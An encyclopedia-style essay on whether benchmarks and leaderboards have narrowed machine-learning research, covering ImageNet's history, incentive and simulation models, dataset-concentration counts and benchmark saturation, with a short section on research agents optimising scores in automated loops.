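# Benchmark chasing in machine learning and the narrowing of research

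## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the claim that they narrow research

In machine learning, a part of artificial intelligence, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers compare their methods mainly by benchmarks, each of which is a shared dataset with a rule for scoring performance on one task. A leaderboard publicly ranks methods or models by benchmark score, and the best score reported so far is called the state of the art, or SOTA. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) observe in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats that score. They call this the field's "iron rule", a phrase they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

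Critics think benchmarks and leaderboards push researchers into benchmark chasing, or choosing research mainly for its chance of raising a benchmark score, and that this has narrowed the field. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over scores, criticizes researchers for treating marginal improvements as the main measure of their work's worth. Defenders reply that competition over scores is the reason the field advanced so fast.

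### How a benchmark works

The best-known benchmark is ImageNet. Strictly, ImageNet is a database of about 14 million photographs, sorted under the nouns of an electronic dictionary, but most researchers use the name for a smaller set that its creators took from it for a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest ran. The version used from 2012 has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. It has 1,281,167 labeled training images, 50,000 validation images for checking work in progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers kept secret. Each team trained its program on the training images, ran it on the test images and sent the answers to a server for scoring.

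Each image carries one label, though a photograph labeled "strawberry" may also show an apple. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image and computed what they called the top-5 error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d_{ij}$$

Here *N* is the number of test images, and *d* is 0 if the program's *j*-th guess for image *i* matches the label and 1 otherwise. One right guess out of five brings the minimum to 0, so the formula gives the share of images on which all five guesses were wrong, and accuracy is 1 minus that share. The organizers also tried a stricter rule that counted only the first guess, and another that penalized confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three rules ranked the teams in the same order, so the organizers kept the simplest.

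Eleven teams entered in 2010. NEC's American laboratory and its partners came first with an error of 28.2%, Xerox's European research center came second with 33.6%, and the last team got 78.7% of the images wrong. This ranking was the leaderboard, and 28.2% was the state of the art until the next contest's winner reached 25.8%. By 2015 the winning error was 3.57%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. It fell to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired the classification contest.

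Such a number supports fairly limited conclusions. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the test score as an estimate of the error the program would make on an endless supply of new images of the same kind. The estimate is good if the test images had no influence on the program, if they are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. The score alone does not show how the program would do on photographs from other sources. The first condition also holds less well as the test set is reused. A held-out evaluation uses data or tasks that played no part in the optimization, and a test set no longer fully meets that definition once thousands of researchers have picked their methods by their scores on it.

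### How the practice arose

In the late 1950s several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored only 19.6% on this data. Other laboratories asked for the data, and Highleyman offered to mail it to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that it was incomplete and not a proper standard. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the low-scoring method, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. This is probably the first documented split into training and test data.

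DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department, funded AI work through the 1960s with few conditions and few results. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, compared speech researchers to "mad inventors" and argued against funding them. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1986, its program manager Charles Wayne required funded projects to have an exact task, shared data and scoring by a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program produced TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. Researchers complained at first that being tested was like being back in first grade, but people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour.

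Benchmarks gave funders a way to follow progress without relying on researchers' own accounts of it, and graphs that helped them defend the budget. Researchers gained credibility and continued support, and could find out within the hour whether an idea had helped. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, adds that rankings reduced quarrels in the field, because two camps that disagreed about theory could still agree on who had the lower error. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) argues that without benchmarks, researchers are left with rhetoric and "incomparable anecdotes", but warns that people can treat a carelessly used benchmark as permission to measure nothing else.

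The practice spread beyond government programs when David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online in 1987. His collection became the UCI repository, whose most popular dataset contains measurements of 150 iris flowers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out in 2012 that many researchers had chased the best iris classifier with no visible effect on botany. ImageNet came next and was vastly larger. Researchers then built suites that combine many tasks to test language models. GLUE averages scores on nine language tasks into a single number, and MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. When Google introduced its first Gemini models, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks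 and claimed the state of the art on 30.

### Concentration, incrementalism and exclusion

The charge that all this has narrowed research bundles together three claims, and they need different evidence.

Concentration is the claim that most work uses a few datasets. It is the easiest to check, because papers name the datasets they use and these can be counted. Concentration is commonly measured with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when researchers use all datasets equally, to 1, when they use only one. A coefficient that rises while new datasets keep being released would support the claim, and wide or quickly shifting use would count against it. Concentration may not be harmful, since researchers need to test methods on the same data to compare them. The textbook chapter *Datasets* illustrates this with researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure and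 saw scores fall by the equivalent of about five years of progress. If every laboratory had collected its own photographs, nobody could have known whether a higher score came from a better method or easier photographs.

Incrementalism is the claim that the field rewards small gains by known methods over larger, riskier advances. In 1995 Lorenza Saitta objected that benchmark comparisons let researchers publish "dull papers" about slight variations on existing algorithms, and a former DARPA program manager mentions the same complaint about that agency's evaluations in *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010). Many papers with small gains are weak evidence for the claim, because small gains can add up to a large one. Supporting the claim requires evidence that reviewers, employers and funders prefer a half-point gain from a familiar method to equally sound work on an unfamiliar one. Evidence that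 bold work fares just as well would undermine it. The critics' case would also be stronger if many of the small gains failed to replicate.

The exclusion claim is that researchers drop methods that do not score well early, or never try them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can favor some classes of model and hold back others. The sociologists Koch and Peterson, as summarized in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that benchmarks suit methods that improve reliably with more data and computing power, and that several rival approaches faded soon after deep learning (neural networks with many layers) took off around 2014. Raji and colleagues give an older example, in which chess drew the AI researchers of the 1960s toward deep search through possible moves and away from other problems.

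Good evidence for exclusion would be a method that lost on an early benchmark, was neglected, and later turned out to be better. Neural networks partly fit this description. Support vector machines matched them on the digit-reading benchmarks of the 1990s, and according to *Datasets* this was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Yet neural networks are also the favorite example of those who defend benchmarks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried considerable stigma until it achieved striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. Similarly, matrix factorization had been proposed for film recommendation by 1998, but its advantage over the usual methods became clear on the leaderboard of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006. Methods that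 nobody ever tried leave no papers to count, so the part of the claim about them is close to untestable from the published record.

Hardt defends benchmarks partly because they put no limits on method. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he sums up the rules as "anything goes" on the training set, followed by a ranking on the test set. The rules do allow any method, but that doesn't show that researchers feel free to spend a year on something that will rank badly at first.

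Critics also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. This complaint is separate from the claim that benchmarks narrow research, because a score could stay reliable while everyone crowded into one method, and people could game a score using many different methods.

### Why the claims can come apart

Researchers who share one dataset may still try many methods, as they did in ImageNet's early years. The leading teams in the 2010 and 2011 contests described images with several hand-designed features and fed these to several kinds of classifier. After a neural network won in 2012, the vast majority of the 2013 entries used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, and almost all of the 2014 entries did. Participation grew over the same period, from 21 teams in the first three contests combined to 36 in 2014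 alone.

The variety of methods can be measured by grouping those that work by the same mechanism into families and calculating the entropy of attempts across them. Entropy is highest when attempts are spread evenly over the families and zero when all fall in one. Between 2011 and 2014 the entropy of ImageNet methods must have dropped sharply, while concentration on the dataset stayed the same. A decisive result on the dataset therefore seems to have made the methods alike, since sharing the dataset had not done so by itself.

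Russakovsky and colleagues note that Fisher vectors, the statistical image summaries behind Xerox's entries, continued to perform strongly in every contest through 2014. The teams that abandoned them were therefore giving up a method that still worked, though they may have done so simply because the alternative was better.

### The missing comparison

The debate over whether benchmarks narrow research is hard to settle, mainly because nobody can observe the same decades of machine learning, with the same people and computers but no benchmarks, and see whether the field would have been broader or slower.

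It is hard for either side to show what benchmarks caused. Campolo quotes the statistician David Donoho's conclusion that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied shared tasks systematically. Shared tasks may have caused that success, or people may set them up where a problem is already easy to score and ready to be solved. Wilson's belief that deep learning might have been delayed by many years without benchmarks is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and so is the belief that better methods were abandoned because they scored poorly. Hardt, who thinks benchmarks worked, concedes that this is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

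Comparing research before and after benchmarks became dominant cannot show whether they narrowed it. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember an earlier field in which everybody knew everybody, DARPA asked for no deliverables, and people judged demonstrations by how astonishing they were. Benchmarks took over in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while the field was expanding fast and statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules, so any change in the breadth of research over that period has at least three possible causes.

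The effect of benchmarks is especially hard to isolate in the deep learning years. Cheaper computing power favors methods that improve with computation, whatever scoring rule the field uses. Companies fund work they expect to sell and hire the people who do it. And if deep networks really are better at recognizing objects and translating sentences, researchers open to every method would have converged on them too. Each of these could lead to fewer kinds of method and more papers refining the leading one, which is the pattern critics attribute to benchmarks. A count of papers can establish that research narrowed, but further comparison is needed to show that benchmarks caused it.

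### Research agents and amplification

Research agents, AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help, can also chase scores. Many work in an automated research loop, in which the agent changes a program, runs it, keeps the change if a score improves, and starts again. The program autoresearch is a minimal example. The score the agent sees and optimizes is called the in-loop score. A careful experimenter checks the result afterwards with a held-out evaluation.

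Wayne's speech researchers went from two tests a year to one an hour, and a loop of this kind removes the researcher from the cycle. In its simplest form, the loop also does by rule two things that critics worry about. It accepts any gain, however small, and it discards any change that lowers the score, even one that would have led to a higher score after five more changes. This raises the question of whether agents that optimize measurable scores would strengthen the narrowing across AI research. A similar worry already exists about science in general. Hao and colleagues state in the title of a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), that AI tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus.

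Agents could still broaden research instead of narrowing it. A failed experiment can't hurt an agent's career, and if experiments become cheap enough, somebody may well have agents run a few thousand on ideas that no doctoral student would risk. Much depends on how varied the agents' proposals are to begin with, and on what their operators tell them to keep. Researchers can study these questions by experiment, for example by running the same agent once with the score visible and once with it hidden, and counting the ideas it tries each time.

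## Models of how a shared score directs effort

Mathematical models and simulations can supply a comparison that history lacks, because the modeler can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Three models are relevant to benchmark chasing. Their makers had employees, behavioral scientists and robots in mind, and none of the models includes a benchmark, so applying them here takes some interpretation. Each result also fails under known conditions, so its relevance depends heavily on whether machine learning meets them.

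### Paying for one task out of two

Economists in the 1980s had trouble explaining why so many employers paid a flat wage even when they could measure output and workers would respond to bonuses. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed that bonuses for measured output can lead workers to neglect their other tasks. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test.

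In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, in the amount $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, in the amount $t_2$. This effort costs the worker $C(t_1,t_2)$ in time and trouble and brings the employer a benefit of $B(t_1,t_2)$. The employer sees only $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and pays a wage of $\alpha x + \beta$. The fixed part of the wage is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the reward for measured work. A worker who dislikes risk, to a degree $r$, values this uncertain wage at less than its average. The worker therefore chooses the two efforts to maximize

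$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^2 \sigma^2$$

The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are these costs for the measured and unmeasured tasks, then $C_1 = \alpha$ and $C_2 = 0$. (Workers still do some unmeasured work because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point.) When the tasks compete for attention, doing more of one makes the other more tiring, so $C_{12}$, which measures this effect, is positive. For each unit that a higher $\alpha$ adds to $t_1$, the worker then gives up $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of $t_2$, where $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it.

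The employer anticipates this and picks the $\alpha$ that makes the total gain, $B - C - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^2 \sigma^2$, as large as possible:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. A noisy measure or a risk-averse worker raises the denominator, which makes the bonus smaller. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, which is worth 2 per hour. The numerator is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the employer should pay no bonus.

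A better measure doesn't help here, because removing the noise makes the bottom line equal 1 but leaves the top line unchanged. By the same logic, a benchmark that measured accuracy perfectly could still draw researchers away from work it doesn't cover.

In the starkest case, a contractor remodels a home. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure care or helpful advice, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. If the contractor finds working quickly and working carefully equally tiring, any bonus for speed moves all of the contractor's effort to speed. Under a flat wage, the contractor will put in a reasonable day and spend it as the homeowner wishes, so a flat wage is better even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

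In research, the measured task would be raising a benchmark score. Unmeasured work would include explaining why a method works, or developing one that will take years to produce results. Reviewers, employers and funders together determine $\alpha$, though none of them chooses its value. The model predicts incremental work to the extent that quick score-raising projects and slower ones compete for the same hours.

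Holmstrom and Milgrom support the model with evidence from fast-food chains. Franchisees of McDonald's and Burger King pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees own the long-term value of their restaurants, so a strong reward for today's sales is less likely to make them neglect it. This evidence fits the model well, but it comes from restaurants rather than research.

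The prediction reverses when each kind of work makes the other easier. Then $C_{12}$ is negative, the numerator grows, and a stronger reward for the measured task increases effort on both. This is probably true of some benchmark work. For example, a team that wants fewer errors on ImageNet has a good reason to find out why its network confuses two breeds of dog.

The problem also shrinks if different people do the two kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A research field could similarly let some labs compete on leaderboards while others have secure funding. This would fail if students from the second group later had to compete for jobs against people with state-of-the-art results.

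### Copying the labs that publish most

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 labs that never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. Its results therefore do not depend on researchers pursuing rewards, which many would deny doing.

Each lab has a certain power, $W$, which is its chance of confirming a hypothesis that is true. It also has a level of effort, $e$, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slow, so the chance that a lab starts a new study in a given time step is $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. Careless work produces more false alarms, and the chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result is

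$$\frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. In the main runs the power stays at 0.8 and effort starts at 75. These formulas give a careless lab an enormous advantage:

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
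| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each step, Smaldino and McElreath's simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes. Over 50 runs of a million steps each, effort fell and false positives became more common, although no lab chose to reduce its effort.

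They then let labs repeat published studies, and penalized a lab whose result failed to replicate by 100 times the credit it had earned for the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, only more slowly. A simpler version of the model shows why. With enough replication, careful labs could earn more on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest totals. Since the top labs started most of the new labs, carelessness continued to spread.

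Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report that an independent program, written only from the published description, gave the same main result as the original. It also exposed a coding error in the original program, which had ignored each lab's own replication rate. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction. With the error fixed, the replication rate climbed to almost 100% after about 730,000 steps, because journals accepted every replication. It fell again once labs became so careless that they could easily get new positive results. Many of the replications were careless too, and the false-positive rate still ended at 67%.

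Real data is compatible with the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it did not rise over that period, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. But large studies are expensive, which could explain much of the low power without any selection among labs.

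According to Smaldino and McElreath, careless work spreads only if negative results are harder to publish, careless work is faster, or both. Otherwise, carelessness doesn't lead to more papers. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, add that hiring must have a bottleneck, and that getting through it must be correlated with a measure people can exploit. They argue that open science and partly random funding can impede the spread of careless work.

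Benchmarks can strengthen or weaken these conditions. ImageNet's secret test labels made it hard for a sloppy team to produce a false success. That protection is weaker when labs score their own methods and choose which comparisons to publish, and heavy reuse of a test set weakens it further.

The simulation has no research topics or method families, so it can't show narrowing directly. Smaldino and McElreath remark that hard problems may take years to produce anything publishable, and that people who pursue them may end up without jobs. They did not simulate this, but extending the model to include it seems reasonable, since advisers can pass on a taste for quick projects to their students as easily as a statistical habit.

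### Progress that leads to a dead end

A score can also misdirect people who have all the time they need. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call an objective deceptive when pursuing it leads a search away from the solution. For example, to get out of a Chinese finger trap, you have to push your fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that has a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the network by trying many versions and making altered copies of the best. The mazes have dead ends that come close to the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes such a maze as a metaphor for search in general, with dead ends standing for solutions that look good but lead nowhere.

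Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm with two definitions of "best" and kept everything else the same. In one version, the best robots were those that finished closest to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, they were those that finished far from where other robots had finished. A robot's novelty score was the average squared distance from its finishing point to those of the 15 robots that had finished nearest to it. These neighbors came from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been novel when they were tested. The program stopped when a robot reached the goal, but gave no credit for getting closer to it.

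*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports the same comparison on two mazes of its own, called "very hard" and "extremely hard". The table gives the number of successful runs in each work.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
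| Very hard | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Extremely hard | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

Selecting robots for closeness to the goal was no more useful than chance on the hard maze, where picking them at random succeeded in 4 of 40 runs. On the medium maze, selecting for closeness did work, but it took about three times as many trials as selecting for novelty. Lehman and Stanley got a similar result with a two-legged robot, which walked 4.0 meters on average with controllers evolved for novelty and 2.9 meters with controllers evolved for distance. *BEACON* (2024) tested a version of novelty search that needs fewer trials, and it was the only method that succeeded every time on another deceptive maze.

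Novelty search fails when the maze has no outer walls, because a robot can wander into the empty space outside and keep reaching new finishing points without learning anything about mazes. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used a task with a much larger range of possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance. However, they also found that using novelty to keep some variety in an ordinary performance-driven search improved that search.

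Novelty search also requires someone to decide which differences count as new. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) set up a search for one corner of a large grid and described each candidate by several points, only one of which mattered. With two irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed, and with three, 29 failed. When they treated candidates with very different prospects as identical, only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. They conclude that finding a good description of behavior may be as hard as solving the original problem.

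This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward novelty in research. A paper can be new because it applies a known method to a dataset nobody has used, which may be like wandering outside the maze. Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty search is simply better, and they suggest using an objective to refine what it finds. They also doubt that it suits pattern-classification tasks (ImageNet is one), where no walls or laws of physics limit the possible behaviors.

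*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on eight problems such as planning a route or finding an equation that fits data. Each model proposed ten solutions per round for 30 rounds. How often a model improved on its own best result, usually by a little, predicted its final score, but the novelty of its proposals did not. Novelty helped only while the search stayed near solutions that already scored well.

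But Zhang and colleagues used a program that built each new round from the top-scoring fifth of the solutions so far. An unusual solution with a poor score therefore had no descendants, whereas novelty search would have kept it and built on it. Their experiment is good evidence that unusual proposals achieve little in a search that selects by score, but it doesn't test a search that keeps some low scorers.

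The maze experiments support the exclusion claim only for problems where reaching a better method requires first trying methods that score worse. Some research problems must be like that and others are not, but we can't learn the proportion from the maze experiments.

### A tweak or a new approach: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher who can finish one project a year has two options. A tweak to a familiar method takes one project and has a 60% chance of adding 0.3 points to a benchmark score. A new approach takes five projects, shows nothing until the end, and has a 30% chance of adding 10 points. The expected gains per project are

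$$\text{tweak: } 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18 \qquad \text{new approach: } \frac{0.3 \times 10}{5} = 0.6$$

The new approach is more than three times as productive and is better by the benchmark's own standard. But a researcher who needs a publishable result this year picks the tweak, because it has a 60% chance of producing one and the new approach has no chance.

Even with five years, a researcher who must have something to show will still choose tweaks, because five tweaks have a 99% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.4⁵), against 30% for the new approach. A researcher whose employer counts papers will also choose tweaks, because five tweaks yield three papers on average and the new approach yields 0.3. The researcher will choose the new approach only if the employer rewards the size of the gain, since the new approach adds 3 points on average and five tweaks add 0.9.

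Tweaks would be the better choice for the whole field if, with everything else unchanged, the new approach had less than a 9% chance of success, added less than 3 points, or took 17 projects or more. Smaller errors in these numbers can combine to the same effect. For example, a 15% chance of 5 points works out at 0.15 expected points per project, slightly worse than the tweak. People tend to be optimistic about their own new approaches, so a researcher who sticks to tweaks may be making the better choice for the field.

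Much cheaper experiments remove the time pressure. If the researcher can run ten projects a year, five tweaks still give a 99% chance of a publishable result and leave time to try the new approach. At 100 projects a year, the researcher could try 20 new approaches. The chance that at least one works is 99.9% (1 − 0.7²⁰), provided that they succeed or fail independently. If all 20 rest on the same mistaken idea, they will all fail. An employer who counts papers would still favor tweaks, because 100 projects would yield about 60 papers if spent on tweaks and about 6 if spent on new approaches.

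An automated research loop can make experiments this easy to run, but if it scores each project separately, it will drop the new approach after the first of the five projects. To avoid this, the operator would have to let the agent finish all five before comparing scores.

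## Counts of which datasets researchers use

Finding out whether researchers crowded onto a few datasets requires counting the datasets used in real papers. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Of the 148 papers with experiments, 55 used data from the UCI repository, and 34 used only UCI data or artificial data. Only one of the 148 explained what its results meant for the subject the data came from.

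Wagstaff worried mainly that machine learning had lost touch with the problems it was supposed to help solve, and the last number supports that worry. The other numbers are weak evidence of concentration. UCI is a collection of many datasets, so the 55 papers may have used different ones, and a count from a single year can't show a trend.

### Rising concentration from 2015 to 2020

Koch, Denton and colleagues made the first count across the whole field in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They used Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook's AI researchers that listed which datasets each paper used and for which task, such as face recognition or machine translation. Volunteers entered tasks and results, and software searched new papers for the names of datasets. Koch and colleagues downloaded the records in June 2021 and left out the smaller tasks. They also left out any use in which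 the paper and the dataset had no task in common, because the software sometimes counted a passing mention as a use. This left 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers, across 133 tasks.

For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets that papers on the task used, $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per dataset. The result is too low when there are few datasets, so they multiplied it by $n/(n-1)$.

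Suppose ten papers use four datasets, with seven papers on the first and one on each of the others. The first dataset's count differs from each of the other three by 6, and the formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. The denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5 = 80. Dividing gives 0.45, and multiplying by the correction of 4/3 gives 0.60.

The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, the coefficient for income is about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa.

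Concentration could appear to rise simply because tasks were growing or new ones were starting. Koch and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that held the size and age of a task constant, and it predicted a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a slightly larger rise, from 0.47 to 0.60, would require two of the ten papers to switch from the second dataset to the first, which is a noticeable but moderate shift for five years.

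The trend was weaker in language processing, where concentration rose in some versions of the statistical model but not in others. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because language researchers form larger communities or because text is easier to collect and label than other data, but they leave the question open.

In the typical task, researchers had made most of the datasets specifically for that task, but most papers used a dataset borrowed from another task. A shortage of new datasets therefore does not explain the concentration. The table gives the median across tasks.

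| Field | Share of papers using borrowed datasets | Share of datasets made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Image generation is an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers tested on data that somebody had developed for generating images.

Koch and colleagues also traced each dataset to the institution that introduced it, using the last author's affiliation. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. This count leaves out the popular CIFAR image sets because they first appeared in a dissertation that was missing from the database of affiliations. Including them would lower the number of institutions to seven.

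They give two reasons why some of this concentration is healthy. Researchers have to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful and to agree that a higher score counts as progress. Large datasets are also expensive, and some need medical records or self-driving car logs that only a few institutions have. These reasons explain a high level of concentration better than a rise in it, unless good datasets were also becoming harder to make. Concentration is risky if the most popular datasets turn out to be flawed. Two of the eight leading face-recognition datasets have been withdrawn, one because of serious ethical violations.

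### Popular datasets and neglected ones

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, taken from a later copy of the Papers With Code records. As many papers used the most used 10% of language datasets as used all the others. In computer vision, the same was true of the top 5%. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, so a lot of people are building benchmarks that almost nobody uses.

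To find out what makes a dataset popular, Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets from 2018 with 20 that researchers had mostly ignored. The popular ones usually suited more than one task. Seven of them had their own leaderboard, while none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. Prestige may attract users, as Koch and colleagues suspect, but leading institutions may also make better datasets.

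Both counts depend on the same website, whose records were incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the site had about a third of the state-of-the-art results. Volunteers probably recorded results on famous datasets more diligently, which would exaggerate the concentration. However, Koch and colleagues found that the missing papers were mostly ones with little impact.

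Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, avoided some of this problem by searching the text of papers. They were building a tool to recommend datasets to researchers and needed examples of which datasets papers had used. Their program recorded a paper as using a dataset if it cited the work that introduced the dataset and named the dataset at least twice in the sections on experiments or results. They checked 200 of these records by hand, and 185 were correct.

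Among the 17,495 papers with at least one recorded dataset, more than half in every field used one of that field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city. The program could recognize only datasets listed on Papers With Code, so it missed papers that used only obscure ones. Even so, the counts are decent confirmation that researchers shared a few favorites, and they don't depend on volunteers to record each use.

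### Saturation

Popular benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to one another, and to the highest achievable score, that the results no longer show which model is better. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. In 460 of them the record grew steadily, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it barely moved for a long time and then jumped.

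In the last group, which makes up more than a fifth of the histories, the benchmark still had room for a large gain after a long period with little progress. A researcher who concluded during that period that the problem was exhausted would have been wrong.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks for language models. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

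$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

SE is the standard error of the gap, or roughly how large a gap chance alone would produce. When the gap is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when its index is 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

That result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model gets 90% of 10,000 questions right and the fifth-best gets 88%. By the ordinary formula, this gap is about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be luck, and the index is practically zero. If the test counts as having 100 questions, the same gap is 0.45 standard errors and the index is 0.82, or highly saturated. They found that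 the benchmarks kept a similar order under both formulas, but only 18% stayed in the same category. So their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, reports that 54.5% of the benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Saturation can mean that models have solved the task. It becomes a problem for research when people keep competing over differences that the test can't reliably measure.

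### From ImageNet to tests of reasoning

Since 2020, researchers have replaced some of the datasets they used most. For *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to identify the datasets in 104,482 papers that 22 conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022. The total number of papers in the collection grew by half over the next two years, so ImageNet's share must have fallen even faster than its count.

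From 2023, many more papers used MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. Researchers also found a new use for COCO, a set of photographs originally meant for finding and outlining objects, in testing models that handle both images and text.

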